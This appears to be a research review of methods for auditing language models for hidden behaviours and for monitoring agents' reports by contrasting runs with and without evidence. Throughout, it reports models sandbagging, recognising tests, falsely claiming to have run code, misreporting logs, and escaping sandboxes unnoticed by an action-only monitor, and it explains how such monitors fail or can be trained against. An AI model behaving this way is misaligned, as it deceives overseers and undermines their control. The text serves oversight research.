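*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* gives the clearest evidence of this. Across 33 models with planted behaviours, training on a single subject left a constant bias that was detectable even on unrelated text. The paper suggests that this bias is a form of overfitting to training examples that all share a theme. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the bias, but sometimes the model also learned the planted behaviour less well. Developers train commercial chatbots on a very wide range of material, so a method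 that depends on this bias may find much less in them.

Clues can also come from the form of the training data. When Kocher and colleagues sorted one planted model's promoted tokens into topics, they found baking and programming, the subjects of its false facts. A third topic consisted almost entirely of capitalised fragments from the headings of the invented documents. A detector could learn to recognise this kind of training without recognising a harmful aim.

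Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to detect. Taylor and colleagues note that a model directly trained to underperform doesn't need to reason about it, so its written reasoning contains nothing for a monitor to catch. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might reveal this in its written reasoning, as Mistral Large did. But they expect training to restore a password-locked model's ability more easily than that of a model protecting a goal. Testing on planted models can therefore make a detection method look either better or worse than it is, depending on the method.

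A method that found the planted behaviour in 80 per cent of AuditBench's models would not necessarily find 80 per cent of the faults in a new commercial model. Researchers chose the benchmark's 14 behaviours because they seemed worrying, and its 56 models are variations on those 14. A commercial model may have faults of kinds that nobody has thought to plant.

Some studies have looked for behaviours that nobody planted. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found, in a result they could confirm by counting, that the newer version used tables in 13.9 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.7 per cent for the older one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* also applies its test to hidden behaviours that arose naturally in openly available models.

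The most prominent example is Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes applying logit diff amplification to a commercial model before its release. Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier checkpoint from its training and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts described invented situations in which the model could misbehave, for instance by falsifying sales records to avoid being replaced. Ordinary testing had already shown that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than Claude Sonnet 4 to remark that such a situation looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks more frequent and often moved them earlier in the reply. In one example, only the amplified model made such a remark.

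Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model may represent a situation as a test even when it is unlikely to say so. However, training had made the remark more likely in general, so the amplified model makes it more readily by construction. A single example therefore can't show what the ordinary model represented in that case.

Amplification also made the model blunter. When a user had stated something false, it sometimes began by offering "a reality check". Anthropic attributes this to training against flattery and suggests that more training of the same kind could make the model rude. Such a forecast could help a developer decide when to stop training. Anthropic had no list of the model's hidden faults to check the results against, so it could examine the changes that amplification brought out but could not count the ones it missed.

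## Whether the signal would hold for more capable systems

Overseers of AI agents now rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they act. Typically, a second language model reads this reasoning and a log of the agent's actions, and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warned in December 2026 that this monitoring is getting less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties the monitoring depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected.

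One reason is that models need to write less. A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, against a monitor that saw only its actions. For earlier models the figure was below 15 per cent. (Mythos refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs.)

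OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models scale. Better pretraining improves reasoning without written steps, and reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write. However, these two abilities are imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor could catch a misbehaving model.

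Self-contrast works on probabilities, so it doesn't require the model to give an account of itself.

### The case for it

Suppose a coding agent reports that all its tests passed. An overseer can run the model again on the same report without the test log and compare the probability of the word "passed" in each case. If it is 0.97 with the log and 0.95 without, the log made almost no difference to the claim.

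The overseer can calculate this disagreement without labelled examples, a stronger model to act as judge, or an understanding of the code. The perturbed copy also improves whenever the agent does, whereas a fixed monitor may be unable to follow what a more capable agent is doing.

The two probabilities are hard to interpret because an agent that reads every log carefully, but whose tests nearly always pass, could produce the same ones as an agent that ignores its logs. Replacing the log with one that shows failures is a better test. The probability of "passed" should fall sharply if the agent is reading the log and stay high if it isn't. However, it is much harder to fabricate convincing contrary results for a month of laboratory work than to make a failing test log.

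### Errors and lies that survive

Comparing two runs cannot reveal an error that both make. This could become a bigger problem as models improve, even if the detector still catches the same share of each kind of error. For example, a model might make 100 errors, of which 60 are shaky guesses and 40 are firm misconceptions. A score that catches three-quarters of the guesses and none of the misconceptions would catch 45 per cent of the errors. If the next model corrects 50 of the guesses and 10 of the misconceptions, 40 errors remain, and the score would catch fewer than a fifth of them.

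Nobody knows whether real models develop this way, since better training might remove misconceptions as quickly as guesses. A score that detects only guesses is still useful if guesses cause serious accidents. But a different perturbation won't easily expose firm misconceptions, because the overseer would have to remove whatever in training caused them, which usually requires already knowing about them.

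A model that lies deliberately must also represent the truth, so a perturbation might disrupt the lie and leave the knowledge intact. This seems to be roughly what happened when noise restored the scores of a Mistral Large model that was underperforming on purpose. However, that model was reacting to a note in its prompt, and there is no general reason why a lie should be more fragile than the knowledge behind it. If training had rewarded a false answer thousands of times, that answer might withstand perturbation as well as the knowledge does.

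The closest evidence comes from AuditBench, the set of models with planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for inspecting a model's internals helped an auditing agent with the easier models. On models trained more robustly not to confess, those tools often made the agent's results worse.

A test that withholds a document can also make a lie look well supported. Suppose a company's accounts show that profits fell by 8 per cent, and the model reports that they rose by 8 per cent. Seeing the accounts might raise the probability of "8" from 0.02 to 0.90, and that of "rose" from 0.60 to 0.90 because the model intends to deceive. The sentence would then have a high PMI, almost all of it from the accurate figure.

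A capable model may also notice the perturbation. In 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A prompt that refers to an attached log when none is attached is an obvious clue, and the copy's answer might then reflect suspicion or confusion as much as the missing evidence. A well-made substitute log would avoid this problem.

### Training against the score

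A developer who trusts the score will be tempted to train on it. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) considers a close relative of this idea. The aim there is to make a model reason its way to answers that it may have memorised, and the obvious method is to reward it for differing from a "contaminated" copy that takes the shortcut:

reward = average of log [p(text under the model) / p(text under the copy)]

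The paper rejects this reward partly because a model can raise it without limit by producing text that is extremely improbable under the copy, whether or not the reasoning improves. In the World Cup example, the document raised the log-probability of "Three" by about 2.1. A bizarre token with a probability near one under the model and one in a billion under the copy would score 20.7. The paper therefore uses a bounded reward instead, which removes the incentive to widen this gap indefinitely, though strange wording could still raise the reward up to the bound.

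This argument comes from the formula and concerns reasoning shortcuts rather than lies. But self-contrast has a further weakness when both runs use the same weights, because training can widen the gap between them by making the copy worse. Suppose the model learns to avoid "Three" whenever the document is missing, and the probability of "Three" without the document drops from 0.05 to 0.001. The PMI ratio then rises from 8 to 400, even though the answer with the document hasn't changed.

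Keeping the score out of training is the natural precaution and probably removes most of the pressure. Some would remain if the developer repeatedly discarded versions that scored badly.

### A difference is not a verdict

A difference in how two models behave can show that something changed without showing what caused the change or which model is right. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) describes the difficulty of identifying the cause in audits of commercial chatbots. If an auditor finds that the model a company serves behaves differently from a reference version, the company might be secretly adjusting the logits, but it might equally be using a newer checkpoint, another system prompt or a different document retrieval method.

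This objection is decisive against treating the difference as a measure of truth, but it matters much less when the overseer has independent reasons to trust what was removed. In the coding example, a separate program wrote the test log, so a report that follows the log is probably right.

### Evidence on size

The best-known result on scale is encouraging. Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding (CAD) on seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The gain from CAD stayed about the same across sizes on news summaries, and they report that it grew with size on the two tasks where the supplied text contradicts the model's training. They suggest that larger models rely more on what they have memorised, which leaves more for CAD to correct.

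The results for other model families make this look less like a general rule. The table shows how many percentage points CAD added for the smaller and larger model in each family.

| Family and sizes | MemoTrap, smaller → larger | NQ-Swap, smaller → larger |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 13B and 30B | 12.0 → 12.6 | 18.1 → 14.3 |
| GPT-Neo, 3B and 20B | 24.8 → 20.2 | 22.1 → 20.7 |
| LLaMA, 13B and 30B | 33.3 → 24.8 | 25.0 → 28.1 |
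| FLAN-T5, 3B and 11B | 3.0 → 6.7 | 1.9 → 4.1 |

The larger model gained more from CAD in only four of the eight comparisons. Even within OPT, the gain on NQ-Swap was smaller at 30 billion parameters than at 13 billion. The explanation about memory has some support, because the larger OPT, GPT-Neo and LLaMA models followed the altered documents 2 to 4 points less often without CAD. But size mattered far less than instruction training, which both FLAN-T5 and today's commercial models have had.

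Above 30 billion parameters, the evidence is thin and mixed. At 70 billion, layer contrast did not improve truthfulness and was close to chance as a detector, but comparing checkpoints did reveal planted beliefs. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave their auditing agent a tool that compares the layer-50 and final predictions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama and keeps only the positions where they disagree strongly, but it provided little benefit on any type of model. The agent identified the planted behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 per cent when a second model wrote varied openings for the target to continue. The largest model of known size in the noise experiments is Mistral Large, at roughly 120 billion parameters.

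One result on a recent model bears more directly on honesty. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, although ordinary test prompts don't reveal this. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* perturbs the model by training a small part of it on examples of a suspected behaviour. Training 5 per cent of the trainable parameters produced false claims at 64 per cent of the level that full training did. The same method produced no instances of two control behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. This agrees with a separate large-scale search, which had found prompts that trigger the false claims but none that trigger the other two behaviours. The perturbation therefore detected a tendency that nobody had deliberately put into the model, although the paper does not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

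For reasoning models, applying the contrast at uncertain tokens improved results on competition mathematics in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but those tests scored only the final answers. None of these experiments used a contrast score to monitor an agent during a long task. The systems that worry AISI are much more capable than any of the models in the table, so extending a trend from OPT to Claude Mythos 5.2 would be little better than guessing.

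### Use by developers

The clearest public case of a laboratory comparing checkpoints before a release is still in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic used logit diff amplification as one of several investigations of that model's internals. The experiments with weight noise described earlier were research projects rather than part of a release process.

Google DeepMind has compared released versions of Gemini using only their outputs. An agent wrote its own prompts, looked for differences and tried to confirm them over at most ten rounds. For example, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines to its refusals to help with weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm. The team suggests using such agents on release candidates but presents the work as a proof of concept.

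Developers mostly measure rare failures by sampling and counting. Reichherzer and colleagues cite several examples, including a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. The true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 900 (at 95 per cent confidence), or some 1,100 failures in a million similar tasks. Amplification could help detect failures that sampling misses, provided that the amplified failures resemble the real ones.

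### Access, cost and long outputs

Reichherzer and colleagues' method requires both checkpoints, a shared tokenizer, and the full next-token probabilities of both models on identical text. Developers have all of these, as does anyone auditing an open-weight model, but an outside auditor of a commercial system usually doesn't. Adding noise requires access to the weights. Diff Mining uses only output logits, as Kocher and colleagues stress, but many providers withhold those too. Without logits, an outsider would have to score the text with a small open model instead, as PMI-Faith does.

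*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that contrasting a model with a perturbed copy doubles the computation. This probably overstates the difficulty for monitoring, because a copy that only scores finished text can process all the words at once instead of generating them one by one, so it takes much less time than the original run. Methods that need ten noisy samples are more demanding. Tang and colleagues save computation by contrasting only at tokens where the model is uncertain, but a monitor that did the same would not check any lie the model told confidently.

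Another way to save computation is to calculate the difference with two small models and add it to a large one. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), which presents a method for bringing out a chosen behaviour during audits, tested this as a variation. It scored worst of all the versions compared, on a measure that rewards both the presence of the behaviour and the probability of the text under the target model. The paper cites an explanation from the technique's inventors, who had noticed that the difference shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer.

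The decay makes sense because both runs read the same growing text. Once a model has written that Argentina won "three World Cups, in 1978, 1986 and", the copy has those words in its input too and can guess "2022" without the document. If the answer repeats "three" a page later, the second "three" will look as if it came from the model's prior knowledge rather than the document. Agents make this worse by taking notes. Removing a test log has little effect if the agent has already written "all tests green" in its plan, and removing the plan too takes away much more than the log. Letting each run write its own text avoids this problem, but the two texts soon differ in wording and order, so the overseer needs another model to compare their meanings.

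Most words carry little signal. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026), a paper on making contrast faster, found that the difference in log-probability between its two models for the token that contrast would choose was below 1.0 at 81.1 per cent of positions. Adding up thousands of small differences hides the few that matter, because the variance of the sum grows with the length of the text. *To Reason or to Fabricate* gives this as its other reason for rejecting the simple reward. If the random part of each difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the tokens are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 5 over 100 tokens and 50 over 10,000. A single false claim that shifted the total by 3 would be hard to detect over 100 tokens and undetectable over 10,000. A monitor would therefore have to pick out individual claims and score them separately.

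### An experiment that could settle it

A useful test would have agents of several sizes, from one model family, carry out tasks and report on them. The reports need to contain claims of different kinds, because a score could do well on one kind and fail on the rest:

| Claim in the agent's report | True? | Honest? | Depends on the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a correct result from the log | Yes | Yes | Yes |
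| Recalls a fact correctly from training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeats an error that someone put in the log | No | Yes | Yes |
| States a misconception from training | No | Yes | No |
| Invents a result without reading the log | Usually not | No | No |
| Reads the log correctly and misreports it | No | No | Yes |

The last row matters most for oversight. The researchers could create such cases by first asking each model neutral questions about a set of logs and keeping those it reads correctly every time. They would then give the model a reason to misreport these logs, such as a note that a failed test will end the project. Some of AuditBench's models could supply further cases, with their unaltered originals as controls.

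One team should prepare the models and another should score the reports, with the type of perturbation, its strength and the scoring threshold fixed beforehand. The scoring team would compare the disagreement signal with token probability, ten ordinary samples, a classifier trained on the intact model's internal states, and a monitor that reads the agent's actions and reasoning. Each method should get the same computing budget and number of labelled examples.

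The team also needs several placebo controls. Removing an irrelevant passage of the same length as the log would show how much of the score comes from shortening the prompt. Replacing the real differences with random numbers that have the same average and spread would show whether the copy contributes any information. The team should also run the whole procedure on two identical, unperturbed copies, as Google DeepMind did with its agents. Any alarms in that run would have to come from the procedure itself.

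The main result would be the share of deliberate falsehoods that each method catches while flagging no more than 1 in 100 honest claims. About 350 falsehoods per method would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 30 per cent from one of 40 per cent, and 5,000 honest claims would give a fairly precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. The most important questions are whether adding the contrast score to the other monitors catches lies that they miss, and whether that advantage holds from the smallest model to the largest. If removing an irrelevant passage works equally well, the score is not measuring dependence on the evidence.

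The researchers would then train half of the models to get good contrast scores and repeat the test with both the original perturbation and one not used in training. If the scores improved but the number of false reports stayed the same, the models would have learned only to pass the monitor. A developer would need this result before using the score to help decide which model to release.
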